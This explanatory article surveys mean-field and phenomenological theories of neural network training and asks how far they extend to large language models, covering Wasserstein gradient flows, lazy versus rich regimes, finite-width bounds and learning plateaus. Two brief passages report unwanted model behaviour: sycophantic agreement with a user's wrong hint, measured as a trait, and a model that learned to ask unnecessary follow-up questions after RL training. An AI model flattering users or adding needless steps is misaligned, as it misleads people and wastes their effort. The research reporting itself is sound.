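# Mean-field and phenomenological theories of neural network training, and whether they extend to large language models

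## What a theory of neural network training tries to describe

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights using an algorithm that compares the network's outputs with examples and changes the weights slightly, often hundreds of thousands of times. Theories of training try to describe how quickly the errors shrink and in what order the network learns the parts of a task.

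Two families of such theories borrow heavily from physics. Mean-field theories treat a very wide network as a population of neurons, each responding only to the average effect of all the others. Phenomenological theories leave out the neurons and use compact laws to relate a few measured quantities, much as Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas. Most mean-field work concerns two-layer networks. Large language models, the systems behind present-day chatbots, have dozens of layers and a far more complicated design, so it is an open question how much of the theory applies to them.

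### Networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, turned into numbers, and θ stands for all the weights. The computation runs through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers.

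The loss, L(θ), is one number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, such as the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L, a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Then it moves every weight downhill:

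θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training is very slow if it is too small, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can increase. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and the optimizers used for large models also rescale the step for each weight separately. The starting weights, called the initialization, are normally random. The program draws each one from a bell curve centred on zero, whose spread the engineer picks. Settings that people choose and gradient descent does not change are called hyperparameters. They include the learning rate, the batch size, the spread of the initial weights, and the network's width and depth.

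Neural network training is an unusual system to study because nothing about it is hidden. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which argues for a physics-like programme called learning mechanics. The code gives the law of motion, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient. But the system is so complex that writing down its billions of coupled nonlinear equations doesn't explain anything, even if every one is correct. A useful theory has to discard nearly all of that detail and find the few quantities that still change in a lawful way without it.

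### Transformers and how companies train them

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an ordinary network of neurons, which works on each token separately. For example, Beam, described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 52 layers with 48 attention heads each, a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It has 501.3 billion weights but uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token, because most layers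 hold 256 alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and send each token to eight of them.

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Beam was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller set of example responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), it mostly affects how the model responds and adds little new capability. In reinforcement learning, there are no fixed targets. The model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The grader can be a simple program. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, it checked mathematical answers against known solutions and rewarded code only if it passed every test. For qualities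 that no program can check, such as faithfulness to a document, Reflection AI used other models as judges. The model's policy is the probability distribution over responses that it gives for each prompt. Reinforcement learning differs from pretraining in a way that matters for theory, because the policy generates its own training data, which therefore shifts with every update, while the pretraining text stays the same however the weights change.

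### Self-consistency

The mean-field idea is much older than its application to neural networks. *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren's introduction for researchers who study the internals of networks, explains it with a neighbourhood bakery. The economy strongly affects the bakery, which has almost no effect on the economy, even though the economy is just the sum of bakeries and other small businesses. In general, each part responds to a background that is itself the sum of the parts, so the parts' responses to a given background must add up to that same background. Most imaginable backgrounds don't meet this condition, and it is often strict enough to determine the background completely.

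Magnets are the classic case. Picture each atom in a piece of iron as a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1) and tends to line up with its neighbours. The exact problem is hopeless for a large piece, because every spin fluctuates and disturbs the ones around it. Early in the twentieth century Pierre Weiss replaced the neighbours by their average value, m. A single spin in a steady magnetic field has an average that is easy to calculate, and here the field comes from the neighbours and is proportional to m. That gives

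m = tanh(m · T_c / T)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1, T is the temperature, and T_c is a constant that depends on the number of neighbours and the strength of their pull. At twice T_c the only solution is m = 0, and the iron is not magnetic. At half of T_c, try a guess of m = 0.5. Spins in that background would average 0.76. Put 0.76 back in and the answer is 0.91, then 0.95, and the sequence settles near 0.96. The iron has magnetized itself with no outside field, and an astronomical number of unknowns has shrunk to one.

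Replacing a spin's neighbours by their average becomes more accurate as the number of neighbours grows. *Why Calculate in Infinite Dimensions?* (Vollhardt, 2022) gives the argument. Suppose a spin has Z neighbours and each pulls on it with a strength proportional to 1/Z, so that the total pull stays finite as Z grows. The neighbours' random deviations from the average partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √Z. Divided by Z, it shrinks as 1/√Z. With 12 neighbours, the remaining noise is about 29 percent of one spin's own deviation; with 5,120, the width of Beam's residual stream, it would be 1.4 percent. With infinitely many weak connections, the mean-field answer is exact. The cancellation requires the deviations to be independent, which is a reasonable assumption for freshly drawn random weights but much less obviously so once training has adjusted them all together.

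The method can go badly wrong when connections are few and strong. In a one-dimensional chain, each spin has two neighbours, and the mean-field equation predicts that the chain will magnetize if it is cold enough. In fact, it never magnetizes at any temperature above absolute zero, because heat breaks the alignment somewhere and no other path connects the spins on either side of the break. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, calls the theory "entirely wrong" for this case. A flat sheet of spins does magnetize, and mean-field theory gets the general picture right but significant details wrong, especially near the critical temperature.

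In a neural network the small parts are the neurons, and a neuron in a wide layer typically has thousands of connections. Dmitry and Lauren tested the loop on a toy problem. They trained a wide two-layer network on inputs with two coordinates, so that each first-layer neuron could be plotted as a point in the plane, and the trained neurons formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each one alone. When the new neurons were combined into their own network, they formed the same clover-leaf shape and reached a very similar loss. When the background was of the wrong kind, the new neurons failed to match it. This is a nice demonstration, but of the most favourable case, because a neuron's activation in a two-layer network depends only on its own few weights and the input, while in a deep network it also depends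 on everything the layers below have learned.

### Derived theories and phenomenological laws

Physicists call a quantity like m an order parameter. Kadanoff uses the term strictly, for the quantity that jumps at a change of phase. In work on neural networks it has come to mean any of the few large-scale quantities that a theory tracks in place of individual weights. A typical example from *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) is the product of a neuron's activations at two moments of training, averaged over all the neurons in a layer. The individual activations depend on the random initialization, but for a fixed depth and length of training, the average approaches a definite value as the network grows. Averages built from the gradients do the same. The theory can therefore predict these averages without knowing the particular initialization.

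Order parameters can also be measured from a network's outputs, without access to its weights. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies traits, which are properties that can be scored from a prompt and response, such as agreement with a user's wrong hint. A trait's average score over many sampled responses is a single number that rises or falls during training.

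Once the quantities are chosen, a theorist can describe their behaviour in two ways. A derived theory, such as a mean-field theory, works out the behaviour from the update rule. A phenomenological law starts from measurements. Kepler's laws, for example, fit the planetary positions that Tycho Brahe had recorded, but Kepler had no correct explanation of why orbits should be ellipses. Newton supplied one in 1684, using a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Similarly, Boyle and others found by experiment how the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas are related, and physicists later derived the same formula by assuming that a gas is made of molecules and adding up their collisions with the walls of the container.

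Deriving the gas law was useful largely because it helped show where the law stops working. The simple law treats molecules as points that do not interact. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals subtracted the volume that the molecules take up and allowed for their mutual attraction. His corrected equation, which Kadanoff describes as a kind of mean-field theory, covers dense gases and even condensation into a liquid, though not very accurately. Nobody could have found those corrections from measurements of thin gases. A phenomenological law may be extremely accurate over the range of its data and still give no indication of where it will fail. This matters for the scaling laws of language models, fitted formulas that give the loss from model size, data and computing power, because their main use is to predict the results of training runs larger than any in the data. Researchers may also see laws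 where there are none. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about developing a theory of training, concede that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple law, or at least none that is visible until someone plots them against the right variable.

### What it means to extend to large language models

Saying that a theory "extends to large language models" can mean that it gives the right hyperparameters, predicts the loss, or predicts the models' behaviour. The Beam report attempts all three.

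Hyperparameters have to be chosen before the main run begins, because tuning the learning rate of a 500-billion-weight model by trial and error would be too expensive. Reflection AI tuned small models and extrapolated, using a formula in which the best learning rate is a product of powers of the model size, the number of training tokens and the batch size. The formula is mostly phenomenological. The dependence on model size is a fit to the small runs, and the exponent for the number of tokens comes from earlier work by others. But the square-root dependence on batch size comes from a mathematical analysis of the update rule, so a single formula can be partly derived and partly fitted. The formula succeeds if the extrapolated setting is close to the best one for the large model, regardless of how good that model turns out to be.

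Reflection AI forecast the loss, which is an average over an enormous number of tokens, by fitting a curve to a series of increasingly large models, starting at about 300 million active weights. The curve has the form L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the amount of computation and b is negative. The finished model matched its predicted performance, and the recipe as a whole scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude in computation.

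Users and safety researchers mostly care about a model's behaviour, which has to be measured by sampling responses and counting. Reflection AI used an equation from population genetics to forecast how much each component of the reward would rise during reinforcement learning, based on measurements taken before it began. With one constant fitted on a single run, the forecasts correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for a simpler baseline built on the best responses the model could already produce in several tries. The same equation predicted whether particular bad habits would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI still had to find some habits by examining responses. After training on tasks with a simulated user, some of which required follow-up questions, the model also began to ask unnecessary ones in other conversations. Even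 an exact forecast of the pretraining loss would not have revealed this, because that loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, and the habit appeared only later, in responses the model wrote itself.

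## The mean-field limit of a two-layer network

Mean-field theory is most complete for a network with a single layer of N neurons between the input and the output:

f(x) = (1/N) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

Here w_i is the list of neuron i's input weights, σ is the nonlinear function, and a_i is the weight on the neuron's activation in the output. The network is called two-layer because it has two sets of weights, the w's and the a's. The theory describes how f changes under gradient descent when N is very large. The factor 1/N largely determines whether the neurons change during training or stay almost where they started.

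### From neurons to a flowing cloud

If two neurons swap places, the output stays the same. So only the collection of pairs (a_i, w_i) matters, and not which neuron has which pair. Picture each neuron as a point in a space with one axis for a and one for each entry of w. The network is then a cloud of N points. If ρ is the distribution of the cloud, the output is an average over it:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) ρ(da, dw)

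For a finite network, this formula is exactly the same sum as before, with a weight of 1/N on each point. It also works for a smooth distribution of infinitely many neurons. Nguyen and Pham (2023), in *A rigorous framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, point out that this lets a theorist treat all widths together and then send N to infinity.

Now let gradient descent act on the cloud. Take the loss to be half the average squared error, and write r(x) = y − f(x) for the gap between the right answer y and the output. Each neuron supplies only 1/N of the output, so its gradient is also proportional to 1/N, and wider networks would train more slowly for no interesting reason. The theory therefore multiplies the learning rate by N. With very small steps, the weights of neuron i change at the rates

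da_i/dt = E[ r(x) σ(w_i·x) ]

dw_i/dt = E[ r(x) a_i σ′(w_i·x) x ]

where E is the average over training examples, σ′ is the slope of σ, and t is the number of steps times the step size (before the factor of N).

The other neurons enter these equations only through r(x). This is the mean-field loop again. Each neuron responds to the network's remaining error, and the remaining error is the target minus the combined output of all the neurons. A single function gives both rates:

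Ψ(a, w; ρ) = −E[ r(x) a σ(w·x) ]

Ψ is low wherever a neuron's contribution would resemble the remaining error, and every neuron moves downhill on it. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) splits Ψ into two parts and compares the neurons to particles of a gas. One part pulls each neuron towards the target, independently of the others. The other acts between pairs of neurons and pushes apart those that compute similar things.

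Neurons at the same point have the same velocity, −∇Ψ, so the cloud moves like a fluid:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

This is the continuity equation. It means that the share of neurons in any region changes only when neurons cross the region's boundary. Smoke in a steady wind obeys the same equation, but here each neuron's velocity depends on the current distribution of all the neurons, which makes the problem nonlinear. The width N no longer appears in the equation.

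Four groups, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, published versions of this limit in April and May 2018. *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, 2018) proved a law of large numbers: as the network widens, the distribution of its weights converges to the solution of the equation. It also showed that the trained neurons become independent of one another in the limit, which probability theorists call propagation of chaos. The neurons start out independent and stay nearly so because each affects the others only through the average. For two layers, this answers the concern that training might spoil the cancellation of random deviations on which mean-field theory relies. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) found that the remaining approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and confirmed this in experiments with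 inputs of up to 25 dimensions. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) used the limit to study whether training finds the best possible solution.

Symmetry can greatly simplify an equation for a cloud in hundreds of dimensions. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen trained a network to tell apart two groups of random inputs with the same centre but different spreads, so that only the length of an input reveals its group. Rotating all the inputs leaves this problem unchanged. An infinite cloud that starts out symmetric under rotation therefore stays symmetric, and it is enough to follow the distribution of a single number, the length of w. This reduction isn't exact for a finite network, because no finite set of points looks the same after every rotation. But when they trained 800 neurons on 40-dimensional inputs, the histogram of lengths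 closely matched the prediction of the one-dimensional equation throughout training.

The equation also predicted failures. When the same kind of network had 320-dimensional inputs and a nonlinear function that first dips and then rises, it ended at either a low or a high loss, depending on the spread of its initial weights. The equation tracked both runs. This makes the theory more convincing than if it had predicted only successes, since wide networks usually succeed.

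### What the convergence theorems assume and guarantee

The loss is not convex in the individual weights, and training can get stuck, but it is convex as a function of the cloud ρ. This is because mixing two clouds mixes their outputs in the same proportion, and the squared error of a mixture is never more than the mixture of the squared errors. Every local minimum over ρ is therefore global, but this alone does not guarantee that a wide network always reaches the lowest loss.

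That doesn't follow, because gradient descent can't mix clouds at will. Neurons have to travel continuously from one place to another. In mathematical terms, training is steepest descent with respect to the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far the points of one cloud must move to form another. Over a short time τ, the new cloud is approximately the one that minimizes

L(ρ_new) + W(ρ_new, ρ_old)² / (2τ)

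and for this reason the literature calls the continuity equation a Wasserstein gradient flow. The flow can stall whenever every neuron sits at a flat point of Ψ. For the cloud to be optimal, Ψ must also be nowhere negative, including in places where there are no neurons. If Ψ is negative somewhere, a neuron at that spot would reduce the loss, but there may be none nearby to move there.

Chizat and Bach showed how to rule this out. Their theorem requires a convex loss and an output that scales simply with a neuron's weights, so that doubling a_i, for example, doubles the neuron's contribution. The initial cloud must also surround the origin, so that every continuous path from the inside to the outside passes through it. A continuous flow can't open a hole in such a cloud, so some neurons always remain in the directions where Ψ is negative. The scaling property then makes those neurons grow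 until the network escapes. In *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Pham and Nguyen call this kind of coverage "diversity" and stress that it holds at every finite time.

The theorem guarantees that if the flow converges, it converges to a cloud with the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't prove that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach thought it unlikely that the flow would never settle but couldn't rule it out. Nguyen and Pham later showed, in their own version of the theorem, that global convergence is impossible when their convergence assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't give the rate of convergence or the number of neurons needed. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, the number was small. They generated the right answers with a network of four neurons, and a second network failed to learn them with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

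Mei, Montanari and Nguyen took another route and added random noise to every step, along with a slight pull on the weights towards zero. Noise lets neurons wander into empty regions, so the initial cloud hardly matters. Under smoothness conditions, the flow then has exactly one steady state, which satisfies

ρ(a, w) ∝ exp( −β Ψ_λ(a, w; ρ) )

where β is large when the noise is small, and Ψ_λ is Ψ plus the pull towards zero. This has the same structure as Weiss's equation for the magnet, with an entire distribution in place of the single number m on both sides. The time needed to reach the steady state doesn't depend on N. However, the proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron, so the guarantee may have little practical force for large inputs.

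### The other scaling: 1/√N and the lazy regime

Most of these results depend on dividing the output by N. Engineers had long done something closer to dividing by √N, because this keeps the initial output of order one. If the initial contributions a_iσ(w_i·x) are random numbers of order one, as often negative as positive, they partly cancel, and their sum is about √N in size. Dividing that sum by N gives an initial output of almost zero.

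The difference during training is larger. Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons and gradient descent shifts each contribution by 0.01, about 1 percent of its size. The shifts add up to 100 instead of canceling, because each one is in the direction that reduces the error. Under the 1/√N scaling, the output changes by 100/100 = 1, which may be all that the task requires. Under 1/N, it changes by only 100/10,000 = 0.01, and changing it by 1 would require each contribution to shift by about 1, its original size. A very wide network with the 1/√N scaling can therefore fit its training data while each neuron stays almost exactly where it started.

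To see what kind of learning this is, follow the output instead of the weights. By the chain rule,

df(x)/dt = E′[ K(x, x′) r(x′) ]

where E′ is the average over training examples x′, and

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i [ σ(w_i·x) σ(w_i·x′) + a_i² σ′(w_i·x) σ′(w_i·x′) (x·x′) ]

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how much a gradient step on the example x′ changes the network's output on x. If K is large for two photographs of dogs, training the network on the label of one also changes its output for the other.

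The same formula for K holds under both scalings, provided that the learning rate includes its factor of N in the 1/N case, but K changes during training only under 1/N. Under 1/√N the neurons barely move, so K keeps its initial value, which hardly depends on the random draw because K is an average over many random neurons. This result also holds for deeper networks. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), Jacot and colleagues proved that as all the layers of an ordinary layered network widen, the kernel converges to a fixed one that depends on depth, for all times up to a chosen limit.

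In the lazy regime, K stays fixed, so the equation for f is linear and nearly everything about training can be calculated. The error splits into independent patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. For squared error, training gives the same function as kernel regression, a classical statistical method. In the rich regime, the neurons move substantially and K changes with them. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under stress. A small force stretches the material in proportion and leaves its internal structure alone, while a large force rearranges that structure. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, recovered kernel regression as a special limit of the mean-field description, so the lazy regime is not wholly separate from it.

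With a fixed kernel, the network can only recombine the features it had at initialization. This is enough for some tasks. Dmitry and Lauren give the standard set of handwritten digits as an example, and addition on a clock face as a counterexample, where networks in the known lazy regimes only memorize the training examples. For some targets, the disadvantage can be quantified. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) considers targets that depend on just one direction in a d-dimensional input, through a polynomial. In the lazy regime, the number of training examples has to grow as a power of d set by the polynomial's highest degree. In the mean-field regime, a power set by its lowest degree (the information exponent in this setting) is enough, so a polynomial with parts of degree 4 and degree 40 needs far fewer examples.

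### One multiplier moves a network between regimes

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that essentially any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily if its output starts close to zero and is multiplied by a large factor. Small changes to the parameters then change the output a lot. Width itself therefore does not make networks lazy. In one experiment, they varied the spread of a two-layer network's initial weights, and training became lazy when the spread was large.

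Simon and colleagues reproduced a version of this experiment in which the multiplier is explicit. A "teacher" network with three neurons supplied the right answers for inputs with two coordinates, and a "student" with 200 neurons learned to match it. The student's output was

f(x) = (α/200) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x)

where σ replaces negative numbers with zero. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably and gathered around the directions of the teacher's neurons, so that a plot of the weights shows what the network has learned. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved, and the plot would reveal almost nothing about the teacher.

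A rough calculation explains the difference. To change the output by 1, the average contribution must change by 1/α, which is 10 in the first run and about 0.03 in the second. Mean-field scaling corresponds to α = 1, and 1/√N scaling to α = √200, or about 14. The two runs lie somewhat outside this range, which makes the contrast clearer. The demonstration is tiny, but it isolates the effect of the multiplier, because the width, the task and the learning algorithm stay the same.

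It also suggests asking which phenomena of a large model resemble those of one limit or the other, rather than which regime the model is in. Dmitry and Lauren argue that the second question has no meaning for a real network, because the regimes are strictly defined only at infinite width. The resemblance may differ between stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models takes place close to the lazy regime, even though a fixed kernel can't account for the features that such models acquire in the first place. For pretraining, engineers can choose the multipliers deliberately using μP, which extends the 1/N idea to networks with many layers.

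In the flow equation, freezing a network fixes Ψ, the landscape on which each new neuron moves. The 2,048 neurons that Dmitry and Lauren trained separately in their test reproduced the frozen network's cloud, which means they settled into the same distribution that had produced the landscape, as in the steady-state equation for noisy training, where ρ appears on both sides.

The new neurons failed to match a background network that was closer to the lazy kind, with weights that had kept more of the bell-curve distribution of a random initialization. The test concerns the end of training, so it gives little evidence about whether the equation correctly describes how the network gets there.

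### How wide is wide enough

The limit is exact only for infinitely many neurons, and nobody trains those. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen gave an early bound on the error at finite width. Leaving out some logarithms, and with sufficiently small steps, the gap between the real network and the equation up to time T is at most about

C · e^(CT) · √(D/N)

where D is the number of weights per neuron and C is a constant. The bound assumes that σ is smooth and stays within fixed limits, and that training uses each example only once. The second assumption is less artificial than it sounds, because very large datasets leave little need for repetition. The factor √(D/N) is harmless: it requires the number of neurons to be large compared with the number of weights in each. In their 2019 paper, Mei and colleagues removed even this dependence on dimension and allowed functions σ that grow without limit.

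The factor e^(CT) makes the bound useless for tasks that require long training. Even if C were only 1, extending the guarantee from time 0 to time 10 at the same accuracy would require e²⁰ times as many neurons, a factor of nearly 500 million. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen didn't expect to improve the bound in general, because their assumptions allow for unstable dynamics, in which small differences grow rapidly.

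Glasgow and colleagues found a class of tasks where they don't. For each neuron in the finite network, imagine a twin that starts at the same point but moves through the landscape of the infinite network. Let Δ_i be the gap between neuron i and its twin. As long as the gaps are small, they obey

dΔ_i/dt = D_i Δ_i − (average over j of H_ij Δ_j) + small errors

The matrix D_i describes how a neuron's velocity changes with its own position, so it measures the local curvature of Ψ. Neighbouring points move towards each other in a valley, which closes the gap, and move apart on a ridge, which widens it. The matrices H_ij describe how one neuron's gap disturbs another neuron. The older proofs applied the worst curvature anywhere to every neuron at all times, which led to exponential growth.

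But a neuron is not on the steepest part of a ridge all the time. Suppose that the target depends on the input through one direction w*, and let α now stand for a neuron's alignment with that direction, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. In the simplest case, where the target is a single polynomial of degree k > 2, the alignment at first grows at a speed of about

V = α^(k−1)

The rate at which gaps grow is roughly the slope of this function, (k−1)α^(k−2), which equals (k−1)V/α. This is the condition on curvature that Glasgow and colleagues call self-concordance, under which twins can separate quickly only where the neuron is moving quickly. Error therefore accumulates slowly while a neuron stays near its starting point, and strong amplification is brief because the neuron soon reaches its destination. Integrating the growth rate over the neuron's path shows that the gap grows by a factor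 of at most (α_end/α_start)^(k−1), however long the neuron takes.

For example, let d = 100 and k = 4. A random direction has a typical alignment of 1/√d = 0.1, so a gap can grow by a factor of at most 10³ = 1,000. Learning takes about d^((k−2)/2) = 100 units of time, ignoring constants. Over that time, an exponential bound would allow growth by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

The curvature condition alone isn't enough, because errors could spread between neurons. One neuron could amplify its error a thousandfold and disturb a second that has not yet moved to the target direction, which would then amplify the disturbance again. To prevent this, Glasgow and colleagues also require that neurons far from the target direction are, on average, only weakly sensitive to one another. This is plausible while the neurons are still spread over many directions. Close to the target, they require a valley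 that pulls neurons in and damps their errors. Under these and some symmetry conditions, they proved that a number of neurons polynomial in d and in the training time is enough. This is apparently the first such result for training times that grow faster than the logarithm of d.

The required width is polynomial in d, but the degree is very high. For the one-direction targets, the theorem calls for at least d^(13k) neurons, where k ≥ 4 is now the lowest degree in the target. With d = 32 and k = 4, that is about 10⁷⁸. In simulations with d = 32, Glasgow and colleagues looked for a task on which the approximation would break down. They compared networks of various widths, starting at 4,096 neurons, with much wider ones. The squared difference between their outputs already fell at least as fast as 1/N, even on tasks that violate the theorem's conditions. They didn't vary d systematically, so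 the experiments can't confirm how the necessary width grows with d. Still, the proofs evidently require far more neurons than the networks need, and the theorem is best read as an explanation of why errors need not explode.

The theorem also assumes that every w_i stays at length 1 and that the a_i are not trained. These restrictions matter because, without them, an infinitely wide network can learn much faster than one of realistic width, as Glasgow and colleagues describe. The infinite network contains some neurons that start out unusually well aligned with the target. If weights can grow without limit, training can amplify these few until they dominate the output, and the network learns in a time of about d^((k−2)/k). A network of realistic width has no such neurons and needs about d^((k−2)/2). For d = 10,000 and k = 4, the infinite network would take a time of about 100 and the realistic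 one about 10,000. The unusually well-aligned neurons make up a fraction of roughly e^(−100) of the total, so a network would need some 10⁴³ neurons to contain even one on average.

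## Predictions about the order and suddenness of learning

The flow equation for a wide network describes all of training, but theorists can solve it by hand only in special cases. They therefore use much smaller models, which they can solve exactly, to find out in what order a network learns the parts of a task and whether it learns each part gradually or all at once. Simon and colleagues compare these models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study to build intuition about more complicated systems.

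### Deep linear networks

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function has the output W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. But the layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for this network. They first used singular value decomposition to split the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data into independent modes. Each mode links one input pattern with one output pattern, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. In data about living things, for example, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker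 one birds from fish.

Let u be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. It is a product, u = ab, where a is the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b is the weight from there to the output pattern. With time in units of one over the learning rate, gradient descent changes them at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, then

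du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting strength. This is the S-shaped curve of an epidemic. Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to u, which is still tiny. Then it speeds up, and finally it levels off at s.

Suppose the data have two modes, with singular values 3 and 1, and both start at a strength of 0.001. A mode with singular value s and initial strength u₀ reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), which is 1.33 for the stronger mode and 3.45 for the weaker one. At time 1.7 the stronger mode is at 90 percent of its final strength and the weaker one is at 3 percent. The loss, which is half the sum of the squared gaps between each mode's singular value s and its current strength u, falls from 5 to about 0.5, stays near that value for a while, and then falls to zero. A smaller initial strength makes the jumps look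 more abrupt. If u₀ is one millionth, the weaker mode doesn't reach half its final strength until time 6.91, but its climb from 10 to 90 percent still takes 2.2 time units.

Without the hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and every mode would reach 63 percent of its final strength at time 1. The stages therefore depend on the second layer of weights as well as the data. The factor 2u is a mode's neural tangent kernel, which grows as the network learns the mode but would stay fixed in the lazy regime.

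The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and initial weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small random weights, using a dataset generated from a branching tree, with 32 items and 1,000 features per item. The learning curves stayed close to the exact solution, with some delay because the modes competed. A network with a tanh function in its hidden layer behaved similarly, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

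In tree-like data, the broad branches have the largest singular values, so the network learns them before the finer distinctions. Infants' concepts develop in a similar order. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also reproduce several other findings about how people learn concepts, such as semantic illusions, which are false beliefs that arise during learning and then fade.

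### Overlaps, plateaus and the information exponent

Theorists use a student network that learns to copy a fixed teacher network to study how neurons divide a task among themselves, which a linear network can't show. David Saad and Sara Solla solved a model of this kind in 1995. Their student and teacher each had one layer of nonlinear neurons, the inputs were random lists of d numbers, and the student was trained on a new example at every step.

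With such inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through their overlaps, which measure how closely two neurons' weights point in the same direction. These overlaps are the model's order parameters. If the student and the teacher have two neurons each, there are four overlaps between student and teacher and three among the student's own neurons (counting each neuron's overlap with itself), for a total of seven regardless of d. As d grows, the random fluctuations average out and the overlaps obey a closed set of ordinary differential equations.

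The loss in these equations often falls quickly, stalls on a plateau, and then falls again. During the plateau, every student neuron overlaps about equally with every teacher neuron, so the student has learned only what the teacher's neurons have in common. The student's neurons are nearly identical and receive nearly identical gradients, so only the tiny differences left over from initialization can separate them. These differences grow exponentially, and the plateau ends when they are large enough for each student neuron to specialize in a different teacher neuron.

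Even a single neuron can stall if the target provides too weak a training signal. A target that depends on one direction w* can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when the inputs are normally distributed. The information exponent k is the lowest degree in the sum, excluding the constant. While the neuron's alignment q with w* is small, the term of this degree dominates, so the growth law q^(k−1) from Glasgow and colleagues' single-polynomial case applies to the whole sum.

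With d = 10,000, a random neuron starts at about q = 0.01. Ignoring constants, it takes a time of about 1 to learn the direction if k = 1, about 5 if k = 2 and about 100 if k = 3. For k = 3, q takes half of that time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02.

As in the linear network, these delays occur because the quantity that drives learning is still tiny. A flat loss curve can therefore hide steady progress, since q may double several times before the loss visibly changes. The precise times apply only to inputs with no preferred direction, and structure in real data could give a neuron a much better start.

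### Learning early and overfitting late

Saad and Solla's student never sees an example twice, so it cannot memorize. When training repeats a fixed set of examples, a large network can eventually memorize them all, including any errors in the answers. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) worked out when this happens.

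Montanari and Urbani studied a two-layer network of N neurons with the 1/N scaling. The target depends on one direction w* and has a linear part, so the information exponent is 1 and there is no long initial plateau. The answers in the training data contain random noise. The number of examples is proportional to Nd, the number of first-layer weights, for instance 0.3 examples per weight. They used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which here gives a closed set of equations for the correlations between weights at different times in training, in the limit of many examples and input dimensions. To keep the equations manageable, they replaced the network's error on each example with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and correlations.

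The equations predict two widely separated timescales. In a time that doesn't depend on N, the neurons turn towards w*, and the training error and the test error (the error on new examples) fall together. The test error then stays roughly constant for a long time. The network begins to fit the noise only at times of order N. Its training error then goes to zero, its test error rises, and the neurons lose their alignment with w*, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final test error is the same as that of a fixed-kernel method, which learns no features.

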